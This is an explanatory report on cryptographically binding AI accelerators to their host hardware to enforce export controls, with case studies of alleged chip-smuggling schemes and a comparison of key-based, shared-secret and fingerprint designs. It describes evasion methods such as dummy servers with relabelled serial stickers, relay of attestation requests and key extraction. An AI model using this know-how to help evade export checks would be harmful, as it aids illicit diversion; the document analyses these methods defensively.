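# Binding AI accelerators to their host systems so that relocated chips refuse to run

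## What does it mean to bind an accelerator to its host?

An AI accelerator, usually just called a chip in the industry, is a processor for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include NVIDIA's H100 and B200. Binding an accelerator means making it work only when particular other hardware is present, such as the board it plugs into, the server around that board, or a group of neighbouring chips. This surrounding hardware is the host. When the accelerator starts up, and perhaps at intervals afterwards, it runs a cryptographic check on one component or set of components in the host, called its partner. If the check fails, the accelerator does no useful work. A bound chip taken out of one machine and sold for use in another will therefore not work there, if the scheme holds.

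Interest in binding AI accelerators comes from export control. In October 2022, the United States imposed sweeping limits on sales of advanced accelerators to China, out of concern that AI could help an adversary with cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance. Once a chip had left the country, however, neither its exporter nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who held it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A "governed" chip has its own circuitry to enforce or report compliance with a rule. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketched one with a security module that blocks the chip from operating unless its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) and its operating licence are up to date. Binding would also require the right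 host to be present.

### From package to cluster

The components an accelerator could be bound to depend on how the hardware can be taken apart. The smallest unit is the package, which holds the processor and its fast memory side by side on a shared connecting layer. PC Gamer notes that both AMD and NVIDIA build their large accelerators this way. The memory, 180 gigabytes on a B200, therefore moves with the processor.

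In many designs the package sits on a module, a small board that carries one accelerator and plugs into a larger baseboard. NVIDIA's module format is SXM, and the B200 comes as an SXM6 module, according to Lenovo Press. NVIDIA sells its HGX baseboard with eight modules from its recent Blackwell or Rubin generations, and the Rubin modules can work with either NVIDIA's own Vera processor or a conventional x86 one. A single type of accelerator may therefore have several kinds of legitimate host.

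The baseboard has chips of its own as well as wiring. A bare HGX B200 board that ServeTheHome saw at a trade show in 2024 carried two switch chips, which route data among the eight accelerators. This matters for binding because the component an accelerator is bound to needs its own electronics to answer a check.

A server combines accelerators with ordinary processors, power supplies and network connections. NVIDIA lists eight accelerators, two switch chips and two Intel Xeon processors for its DGX B200 server, which draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. Cables join servers into a cluster. One reference design, in NVIDIA's *Appendix C*, grows four servers at a time to 32 servers, or 256 accelerators, and allows for larger systems. The biggest clusters for training AI models have more than 100,000 accelerators.

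Cables and SXM modules can be unplugged, but some accelerators are soldered in place. NVIDIA's GB200 combines Blackwell accelerators with the company's Grace processor, and its accelerators are permanently soldered to the board, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra “B300” AI GPUs For GB300 Servers* (2024). SemiAnalysis describes that board as a single item that holds the accelerators, the Grace processor, 512 gigabytes of additional memory and the power circuitry. NVIDIA planned a socket for the next version, the GB300, to make servicing easier, but then went back to the more fixed board. The investment bank KeyBanc, as relayed by Wccftech, attributed the change to signal loss in the socketed design. AMD already puts its MI300A accelerator in a socket much like a server processor's.

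Soldering an accelerator to its board already binds it crudely. A thief can lift an SXM module out of its baseboard, but in a GB200 system, where the accelerators are soldered down, it is easier to steal the whole board. Cryptographic binding would therefore add most where the accelerator is easiest to remove. It would still add something to soldered boards, because a workshop with the right equipment can take a soldered package off and mount it elsewhere. Such work can reach industrial scale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres.

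### Keys, signatures and attestation

An accelerator needs a key pair to recognise its partner, because anyone could copy a printed serial number or a number stored in ordinary memory. A key pair consists of a private key, which stays inside the device, and a public key, which can be given to anyone. The two keys are mathematically related numbers, but working out the private key from the public one is meant to be infeasible.

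A device can use its private key to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. The device thus proves that it holds the private key without disclosing it. A partner could identify itself to an accelerator by signing a message that the accelerator has just generated.

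Binding fails if the owner can extract the private key, because a counterfeit partner could then use it to pass as the real one. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about location checks, where an owner could copy one chip's key onto another and have the second chip answer as the first. Designers therefore keep the key in a root of trust, a small protected circuit with its own code that also checks the device's firmware before it runs. The manufacturer signs each firmware release, and the root of trust verifies the signature and can stop the start-up if the signature is invalid.

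The root of trust needs to get the manufacturer's public key in a form the owner cannot replace. This is commonly done with one-time fuses, which are memory bits on the chip that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset. A row of fuses can store a short fingerprint of the key. O'Gara and colleagues also list blowing fuses as one way to deactivate a chip after it has detected tampering. The permanence of fuses is awkward for binding because a partner recorded in them is hard to change, both for a thief and for a technician who has to replace a broken board.

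Attestation puts these pieces together. It is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware it is running, and data-centre accelerators already produce such statements. NVIDIA explains how its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses them:

1. A program on the server collects measurements from the accelerator, which are in effect fingerprints of its firmware and configuration.
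2. The accelerator signs the measurements with credentials stored on the device, which trace back to NVIDIA's root of trust.
3. The program sends the result to an NVIDIA verification service.
4. That service compares the measurements with reference values from the time NVIDIA built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or on demand on Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware. The older H100 also supports attestation, and Intel's own verification service can check H100s singly or in groups. NVIDIA describes the monitoring program on the server as read-only. A failed check appears on an operator's dashboard, but the program does not stop the accelerator from computing. This kind of attestation also covers the accelerator's own state, but does not by itself establish that the accelerator belongs on the board where it is installed.

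### Four choices

The closest idea to binding in the AI governance literature is what O'Gara and colleagues call component pairing, in which components compare identifiers and do not work in new combinations. They mention it briefly as a defence against people who take hardware apart and reassemble it. Anyone building a product from this idea would have to settle four things.

Binding designs differ in the partner, meaning the hardware an accelerator is bound to. It could be the baseboard, the server's main processor, the other accelerators in the server, or much of a cluster, as in proposals for a "fixed set" of chips that may connect at high speed only to one another. With a larger partner, more hardware has to move together for the accelerator to keep working, but there are also more components that can break.

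Bindings also differ in how specific they are. With maker-level binding, the accelerator accepts any host that carries one manufacturer's signed firmware. The chip has to store only that manufacturer's key, or a fingerprint of it, but a stolen module will run in any other server of the same brand. Unit-level binding ties the accelerator to one individual board, server or set of chips, so the module would not run even in an identical server in the next rack. This requires an extra step, enrolment, in which someone registers the accelerator and its partner with each other, and a procedure for changing the record when a part fails.

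Something also has to carry out the check. Phone makers who tie replacement parts to a particular phone generally have the phone check the part. That would do little for export control, because a smuggler could move the accelerator to a host that performs no check. The accelerator therefore has to do the checking, or at least depend on the result. The accelerator and host could also check each other. An outside server could do it too, as in NVIDIA's attestation service, but the accelerator would then need a network connection, and some operators keep their most sensitive systems off outside networks.

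The last choice is what the accelerator does when the check finds a mismatch. It can refuse to run, run slowly, or keep running and report the problem. Refusal has a precedent in Secure Boot, a common feature that stops a computer from starting with unauthorised firmware. Slowing a misplaced chip would leave it usable for testing or light work but remove most of its resale value. Reporting does the least harm when the check is wrong, which will sometimes happen. If each accelerator falsely failed once in 10,000 days, a fleet of 100,000 would see about ten false alarms a day. If each false alarm meant a refusal, it could interrupt a training run that many other chips were working on. O'Gara and colleagues warn that, for governance mechanisms in general, an error rate that is negligible for one chip can become an operational problem across thousands.

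These choices are largely independent, so "binding" covers very different products. The term includes a module that starts only on boards with one server maker's firmware, and a module that drops to a tenth of its speed when it is removed from one specific board.

### Location checks, licences and seals

Several other mechanisms aim at the same problem, and it is easy to run them together with binding.

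A location check narrows down where a chip is, while binding tests what the chip is connected to. In the version that CNAS favours, a server at a known site sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Slower signals and delays in real networks make the estimate less precise, but they cannot make a distant chip look near.

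An expiring licence permits a certain amount of use and then has to be renewed, while a binding check can keep passing as long as the partner is there. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences as signed keys that each unlock a set quantity of computation on one chip. A licensing authority can decline to renew a licence, but binding alone gives nobody that power. Some owners may see this as an advantage of binding.

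A tamper seal responds to physical interference with a device, while binding responds to a change in the device's surroundings. Some seals only leave evidence for an inspector, while others act, for instance by deleting the device's keys when someone opens the enclosure. A seal does not detect a chip's move to another server if the move leaves the seal intact. The two work well together because binding is only as secure as the protection around its keys.

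The main limit of binding, compared with a location check, is that it can show only what hardware an accelerator is attached to, not where it is. If someone flies an entire server to another country with its accelerators still attached to the baseboard they enrolled with, every signature will still verify, because no step of the check involves geography. Binding can also raise false alarms. An engineer who moves a module between two servers in the same room will trigger a unit-level mismatch, although the move breaks no export rule.

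### What exists and what does not

Most of the techniques needed are already used in commercial products. CNAS reported in 2024 that NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators already verified their firmware and blocked a return to older versions, though probably not well enough to withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip. Intel sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors. Some server processors lock themselves to one manufacturer's boards, and phone makers have paired parts with phones for years.

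Location checks have moved past the proposal stage. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators must use its Fleet Intelligence service to show where each one is, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The service covered more than 100,000 accelerators by then. None of the checks that the Chip Security Act would accept as drafted ties a chip to its host. They are facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarised its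 requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

No AI accelerator is known to ship with binding meant to enforce export rules. Binding for that purpose is still a proposal, and a less developed one than location checks or licences. It would require a partner component with a protected key, firmware that acts on a mismatch, and much stronger defences against an owner with physical access to the hardware. The defences would probably take the longest to develop. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough for its own broader design, a security module with operating licences.

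## How are controlled chips moved today?

A binding check can catch a smuggler only if the accelerator is separated from the hardware it is bound to, which depends on the form in which it is shipped. Smugglers have shipped complete servers, baseboards with all their modules attached, and smaller lots of separate accelerators. Chinese workshops also unsolder chip packages from one board and mount them on another. Prosecutors tend to call all of this hardware "GPUs" (graphics processing units), so it is seldom clear from the headline number in a case which form was shipped.

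### Complete servers

The largest smuggling indictment to date concerns complete servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

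The servers held B200, H100 and H200 accelerators, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say Chang then arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

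The real servers had already left for China, so the group allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummies, non-working copies of Supermicro's machines. Supermicro's auditors visited in August 2025. Some of the same dummies were on display again in December for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes.

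A printed serial number shows only where the sticker is, and anyone who can loosen the glue can move it to an empty case. Even without binding, an inspector could instead have switched on each machine and requested a fresh attestation from its accelerators, which a non-working dummy cannot produce. The inspector would also have had to rule out a relay, in which the dummy forwards the request over a network to the real server in China and returns its answer, but this does not require binding either.

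Binding would probably have done little to stop these shipments, because the accelerators travelled with their baseboards and main processors. Binding the accelerators to a whole cluster would not obviously have helped either. The indictment alleges that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use most of what it ordered, which suggests the servers left before anyone had installed them in a cluster. The manufacturer could have stopped them only by controlling the first enrolment and refusing to enrol servers that turned up in the wrong place.

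Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The trial moved to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in August that an internal investigation had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, 2026).

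Other recent cases also involve servers. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior NVIDIA manager and two Supermicro employees, over forged documents that allegedly hid exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). On 1 October, US agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

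Lui allegedly smuggled GPU servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false papers that named permitted buyers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, the $300 million in the alleged scheme would buy a little over 1,000 servers.

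### Baseboards and separate accelerators

Operation Gatekeeper, which US officials announced in December 2025, appears at first to involve loose chips. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". Hsu and his firm, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. The Wire China reported that two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty.

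Most of the goods in the case against Gong were baseboards. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement, reproduces photographs from a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One shows a baseboard with eight SANDKYAN labels. The crew counted its work in "units", which O'Neill takes to mean baseboards, and once reported finishing 60 in a day. Sixty full boards would carry 480 accelerators.

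An undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025 and watched two workers unbox baseboards and cover the original labels. One said this was for "export purposes". By the next day the crew had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes and added stickers that described the contents as an "Adapter Group". The shipping company used similar descriptions in its export filings and stated that no licence was required. Newly arrived pallets also contained complete servers fitted with A100 baseboards.

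Some of the goods may have been separate accelerators. An invoice on one pallet listed 100 H200s bought by an Australian company. Since 100 is not a multiple of eight, the order cannot have been only full eight-module baseboards. It might have included cards, which plug into a standard slot in an ordinary server, or modules sold individually. O'Neill does not say which.

Hsu's first purchase was 60 H100 baseboards, which Hao Global bought from Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. Hsu told Lenovo that they were for an American customer, but a courier took them from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The next order, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand, was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 accelerators, at $55.6 million. Commerce Department agents stopped Hsu from exporting the chips through Atlanta in February 2025.

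The smugglers identified hardware by looking at it. When agents removed the goods from the New Jersey warehouse, the ring assumed that thieves had taken them and offered a $1 million ransom. The ring paid after its inspectors opened the SANDKYAN boxes, compared the contents with photographs of NVIDIA labels, and were satisfied.

Whether binding would stop a smuggled baseboard depends on what each accelerator is bound to. If it is bound to the baseboard or the other modules on it, it will pass the check in any server that accepts the board. Binding it to a part elsewhere in the server, such as the main processor, would make the check fail, because that part would stay behind. But Hsu was buying boards from a distributor, and a board sold as a component may never have had a host server. It would need to enrol with one on arrival, so the result would again depend on who could authorise enrolment.

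A Florida case comes closer to a trade in separate accelerators. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, partly through Janford Realtor, a company it says never handled any property. NVIDIA sold the A100 both as a card and as a module, and we can't tell from the number of GPUs which form these took. Law enforcement disrupted two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s. The group would apparently ship hardware in whatever form it could get.

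Very small lots probably also consist of separate parts. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, lists a college student with six chips and a Shenzhen merchant with 60. It also describes 2024 newspaper investigations that found more than 70 Chinese distributors, many with only dozens of chips. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time. Those orders could just as well have been for servers, since a seller who quotes a number of chips may be counting the ones inside complete machines.

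### Transplanted chips, adapters and repairs

Workshops in China do the kind of rebuilding O'Gara and colleagues noted. They take the processor off an RTX 4090, a gaming card, and solder it to a new board with a slimmer cooler, so that several cards fit side by side in a server. Some rebuilt cards have 48 gigabytes of memory instead of the original 24. The workshops have since done similar work on the newer RTX 5090.

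A data-centre accelerator is harder to transplant onto a new board because its package is larger, its memory sits inside the package, and it needs a board designed for its power supply and connections. The Gong complaint and the Supermicro-linked indictment describe boards and servers but don't mention bare packages. Transplants therefore matter mainly because workshops could turn to them if binding made them worthwhile. A processor that checked for a key elsewhere on its old board would not start on a new one unless the workshop also moved the chip that holds the key.

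Adapters do a similar job without soldering. Online sellers offer small carrier boards that let NVIDIA's older server modules, mainly the V100 and to some extent the A100, run in an ordinary computer's expansion slot. They suit hobbyists and small laboratories because the module loses most of its fast connections to other accelerators. Binding would stop this use, since a simple carrier board has no protected key and cannot pass a check. But none of the prosecutions described above is based on such an adapter, so there is little reason to think that blocking adapters would affect most of the trade.

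Smuggled hardware also wears out, and a trade in repairing it has grown up in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms specialised in the work, mostly on H100s and A100s. One said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for up to 256 servers that reproduced the conditions in a customer's data centre. Another said it repaired up to 200 a month and charged about a tenth of a chip's original price. NVIDIA told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, which leaves the work to independent firms.

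Against servers smuggled whole, binding may be most useful for hindering repairs. Today, a technician can move a working module from a dead baseboard to another. With unit-level binding, the module would not run on the new board until someone authorised a re-pairing, which the manufacturer could decline to do. The server would start normally in China but become harder to keep running as its parts failed. How much computing this would deny depends on how often boards fail and how soon repairers find a way around the check.

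### How much moves in each form?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The estimated number of actual chips is lower, about 466,000, because chips such as the B200 each count as more than one H100.

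Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with reported diversions, allowed for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each might sell, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

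The estimate's weakest input is the detection rate, which nobody has measured directly for chips. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, guided partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate also leaves out computing that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, which US rules generally allow. Binding would not affect that use, because the hardware stays where it is.

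Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions lists about 157,000 chips. It does not record the form in which they moved, but the cases above make a rough sorting possible:

| Form | Cases | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Complete servers | Supermicro-linked | about 80,000 | 51% |
| Unknown | Megaspeed | 50,000 | 32% |
| Mainly baseboards | Hao Global (Gatekeeper) | 1,776 | 1% |
| Cards or modules, unclear which | Janford Realtor (Florida) | 400 | less than 1% |
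| Not sorted | Eight other cases | about 26,500 | 17% |

The shares add up to just over 100% because the entries are rounded and sum to slightly more than Epoch AI's total. The Hao Global figure is much smaller than the roughly 7,000 chips CyberScoop found in Hsu's court documents because that number includes attempted exports, while Epoch AI counts only chips believed to have reached China.

About half of the chips in the table allegedly moved as complete servers, both by number and by computing power (141,000 of 282,000 H100-equivalents). The largest unknown is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported hardware containing at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The table includes the difference of 50,000, although it is unknown whether those GPUs went to China or in what form they moved. If all of them went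 to China as complete servers, the share would rise to 83%.

The server share depends heavily on the two largest cases, the Supermicro-linked one and Megaspeed. The Supermicro-linked indictment specifies a value only for the servers that reached China in the spring of 2025, $510 million, but alleges that most of the rest went there too. Epoch AI therefore used a range from half to all of the $2.5 billion total. Counting only half of the 80,000 chips in that case, and changing nothing else, lowers the server share to about 34%. Counting all 80,000 but removing Megaspeed raises it to 75%.

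These are mostly allegations, and the table is only a sample of detected cases. A scheme worth billions that runs through one manufacturer is easier to detect than a traveller carrying a few cards in a suitcase, because it leaves invoices and shipping records and gives compliance staff many chances to notice. The sample may well therefore understate the trade in separate accelerators, though moving 80,000 chips a few at a time would take a great many trips.

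If binding made separate modules and baseboards worthless outside their original servers, smugglers could buy complete servers instead, as several of these groups allegedly did already. They would pay more for freight and have bulkier goods to hide. It is hard to judge from past cases whether this would reduce the number of chips smuggled or only change the form in which they are shipped, because none of those cases involved bound hardware.

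## How would an accelerator recognise its own host?

The most direct method is for the accelerator to store its host's public key and request a fresh signature from the host at every start. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes most of the circuitry this would need, although for licensing rather than binding. In that design, the chip sends a random number to a licensing authority, which may be far away, and stops working unless it receives a valid signed reply. A binding scheme could run the same exchange with a part on the same board.

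### The exchange, step by step

Let A be the accelerator, P its partner and M the accelerator's manufacturer. P and M each have a private key, written priv(P) and priv(M), and a public key, written pub(P) and pub(M). A leaves the factory with pub(M) built in. Sign(k, x) is the signature on message x made with private key k.

1. Enrolment: an authorised person reads pub(P) from the partner. The manufacturer signs a pairing record, R = Sign(priv(M), ID(A) and pub(P)), which states that this accelerator belongs with this partner.
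2. Storage: A checks R with pub(M) and saves pub(P), or a short fingerprint of it, where the owner cannot overwrite it.
3. Challenge: at start-up, A generates a random number N, called a nonce, and sends it to P together with ID(A).
4. Verification: P returns S = Sign(priv(P), N and ID(A)). A tests S with pub(P) and starts work only if the test succeeds.
5. Repetition: A sends new nonces while it is running and stops if valid answers stop arriving.

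Enrolment at the factory gives smugglers the fewest opportunities. The manufacturer can pair eight accelerators with a chip on their baseboard before the board leaves the factory, but it cannot pair them there with a part added later, such as the main processor that a server maker installs. For that, someone would have to enrol the finished server on site, and the manufacturer would sign the record remotely after checking the buyer and the location. The simplest option is an accelerator that binds to the first partner it is connected to. This needs no signature or network connection, but a new module smuggled to Shenzhen in its original box would then bind to a server there.

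Petrie would put the authority's public key in mask ROM, which is part of the chip's fixed wiring and can't be changed after manufacture. This works for pub(M), which is the same for every chip, but not for pub(P), which is different for every board, because all chips made from one mask have the same wiring. A 256-bit fingerprint of pub(P) could instead go into one-time fuses. Alternatively, R could be stored in ordinary rewritable memory, even on the host, because any change to it would invalidate the manufacturer's signature. Re-pairing would then mean issuing a new record, and the accelerator would need a counter in fuses to reject old ones. In both cases, the owner may read pub(P) but must not be able to replace it.

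The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying recorded answers. Petrie suggests 128 random bits. If an accelerator ran a check every minute for five years, an eavesdropper could collect about 2.6 million answers, and the chance that the next nonce matched one of them would be roughly 1 in 10³². This holds only if the nonces are random, which is hard for outsiders to verify. Petrie also describes an alternative nonce that combines the chip's identity with a counter stored in fuses. Daily licences would use about 2,000 fuse bits in five years, but a check every minute would use 2.6 million, so for binding the counter is practical only for checks at start-up.

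Without repeated checks, one genuine partner could start accelerators in several machines in turn. Under unit-level binding, the eight accelerators enrolled with one baseboard could then run in eight different servers. Under maker-level binding, one board could start any number of accelerators. Petrie's chip has a usage allowance that would prevent this. The allowance is zero at power-on, rises with each valid reply and falls with each operation, and the chip halts when the allowance returns to zero. A larger allowance lets the chip keep working through brief faults but also makes it easier for machines to share a partner. If each exchange took a second and allowed an hour of work, one board could in principle keep 3,600 accelerators running in rotation, or 60 if each exchange allowed only a minute.

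### One baseboard, two servers

Suppose a baseboard carries eight accelerators, A1 to A8, and a security chip P, and all eight accelerators have enrolled with P. When a technician switches on the server, each accelerator verifies its own firmware and generates its own nonce, N1 to N8. P signs eight different messages and returns the signatures S1 to S8. All eight verify with pub(P), and the accelerators begin work. The exchange needs no outside network, and no accelerator depends on another's result.

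Suppose someone moves A3 to an identical baseboard with a different security chip, Q. A3 generates a new nonce, and Q signs it with priv(Q). The signature is genuine, but A3 checks it with pub(P), so the check fails and A3 does no work. The seven other accelerators on that board start normally because they enrolled with Q. The seven still on A3's original board also start normally, because they check P, not A3. A spare module in A3's old socket would fail until someone enrolled it.

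The new owner could change the server's software to report a match, but A3 requires a signature. Replaying S3 from the original server would also fail, because S3 covers N3 and not the new nonce. Overwriting pub(P) with pub(Q) would require a pairing record signed by the manufacturer. The owner would have to extract P's private key, relay the nonce to P, or attack A3 itself.

Under maker-level binding, A3 would start after the same move, because Q would present a certificate that the maker had signed. If someone moved the whole baseboard instead, P would move with the accelerators, and all eight would pass.

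### Shared secrets and split keys

The exchange above uses a stored public key, but an accelerator could recognise its host in other ways. These methods differ mainly in what a thief gains by copying the data stored on either the accelerator or the host.

| Variant | In the accelerator | In the partner | If someone copies the accelerator's data | If someone copies the partner's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
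| Stored partner key | Partner's public key | Private key | No gain | The copy passes as the partner for every accelerator enrolled with it |
| Shared secret | Secret key *k* | The same *k* | The copy passes as the partner | The copy passes as the partner |
| Split key | Share *a* and encrypted firmware | Share *b* | Not enough without *b* | The accelerator, which still has *a*, can start elsewhere |
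| Chip fingerprint | Partner's public key | A circuit that regenerates the private key | No gain | No stored key to copy, but a key captured in use works like a stolen one |
| Board fingerprint | Reference measurement of the wiring | Only the wiring itself | No gain if the owner cannot overwrite the reference | The copy would have to match the wiring's physical irregularities |

If the accelerator and its partner share a secret *k*, the accelerator sends its nonce and the partner returns a short code computed from the nonce and *k*. The accelerator computes the same code and compares the two. Chips that do this are on sale, and Analog Devices' *Fundamentals of SHA-3 Master/Slave Mutual Authentication System* describes a pair that authenticate each other this way with a standard hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint.

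The drawback is that every accelerator now holds a secret worth stealing. Petrie therefore recommends a different secret for each chip, so that extracting one does not unlock the rest. Enrolment also becomes harder, because *k* has to reach both parts without anyone reading it on the way. One possible answer comes from Analog Devices' *Protect Your R&D Investment with Secure Authentication*, which describes how a company that licenses out a design can have the secret loaded into the security chips before an outside manufacturer receives them. The company then knows how many valid chips the manufacturer has. An accelerator maker could use the same method to limit how many working baseboards a contractor can assemble.

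A split key removes the yes-or-no comparison, so an attacker cannot get past the check just by forcing a "no" to become a "yes". The accelerator holds share *a*, the partner holds share *b*, and a hash of the two gives the key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware or memory. In the wrong host, the hash gives the wrong key and the firmware stays unreadable. *SMA* (Guin, Bhunia and colleagues, 2016) describes a related scheme for whole electronic products. The hardware verifies a checksum of the firmware at power-up, and the firmware needs a unique hardware fingerprint, the system ID, to produce correct results.

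But *b* is the same at every start, so anyone who records it on the wires can supply it later. To prevent this, the partner would have to send it over an encrypted link and the accelerator would have to authenticate the partner, which again requires a stored key or a shared secret. A split key is therefore better as an addition to those methods than as a replacement for them. It also complicates updates, because the manufacturer must either encrypt each firmware release separately for every pair or let each pair unlock one common firmware key. If that common key leaked, every pair would lose the protection.

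### Fingerprints in chips and wiring

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that produces data from the tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique. In one kind, a challenge selects a path through the circuit, and the response depends on which of two signals arrives first. A partner could use a PUF to regenerate its private key at each power-on, so its memory would not hold the key while the power is off. The rest of the exchange would stay the same.

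PUF responses are noisy, whereas a correct digital signature verifies every time. *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (2024) distinguishes false rejection, when a circuit fails to match its own earlier responses, from false acceptance, when a different circuit matches them. Loosening the threshold for a match makes false rejection less likely and false acceptance more likely. A key derived from a PUF response also needs error correction, because a single wrong bit makes it useless.

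The amount of noise varies with the circuit. In *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (2016), about 1.3% of bits changed between readings of the same chip, and the calculated false acceptance rate was 2.4 in 100,000. *Design Exploration and Security Assessment of PUF-on-PUF Implementations* (2022) simulated noisier circuits. With 10% of bits wrong, bringing failures down to 1% took 200 challenges, of which 170 had to be answered correctly. With 30% wrong, it took 400 challenges. Even a 1% failure rate would be a nuisance in a server with eight accelerators. If each had an independent 1% chance of rejecting its own host, at least one would be left idle in about one start in 13.

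Researchers have also used such checks inside a package. *SAFE-SiP* (2025) re-authenticates the small chips in a package at each secure start and disables any that do not match. *InterPUF* (2026) first authenticates the layer that connects the chips, using new random values at every start. Both designs include the refusal that binding needs, but by themselves they would not tie an accelerator to a host, because everything inside a package moves together.

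Each circuit board has its own irregularities, which an accelerator could measure without a partner chip. Wang, Han and Tehranipoor (2019), in *System-Level Counterfeit Detection Using On-Chip Ring Oscillator Array*, did this with eight ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that switch back and forth. Their speed depends on manufacturing variations in the chip and on its supply voltage. At certain clock frequencies the board's power layers resonate, and the voltage drops by an amount that depends on the board's exact dimensions. A reading away from resonance therefore identifies the chip, while a second reading at resonance, which was 847 megahertz in this study, also reflects the board.

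The researchers compared ratios to allow for ageing. If *Tᵢ* is the period of oscillator *i* at enrolment and *T′ᵢ* is its period now, the chip passes when |*T′ᵢ*/*Tᵢ* − *c*| ≤ 0.0022 for all eight oscillators, where *c* is the average ratio. If the chip slows evenly, *c* changes but the differences do not. The board passes a similar test at resonance, with a limit of 0.0025. The whole measurement takes about 40 microseconds.

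The researchers tested the method on 120 development boards with reprogrammable chips. They took 30 genuine chips off their boards and soldered them to boards from another fabricator, much as the Chinese workshops do with gaming processors. The method correctly passed all 30 chips and rejected all 30 boards. A classifier that also covered counterfeit chips on genuine and cloned boards was 97.62% accurate, which corresponds to two mistakes in 84 test boards.

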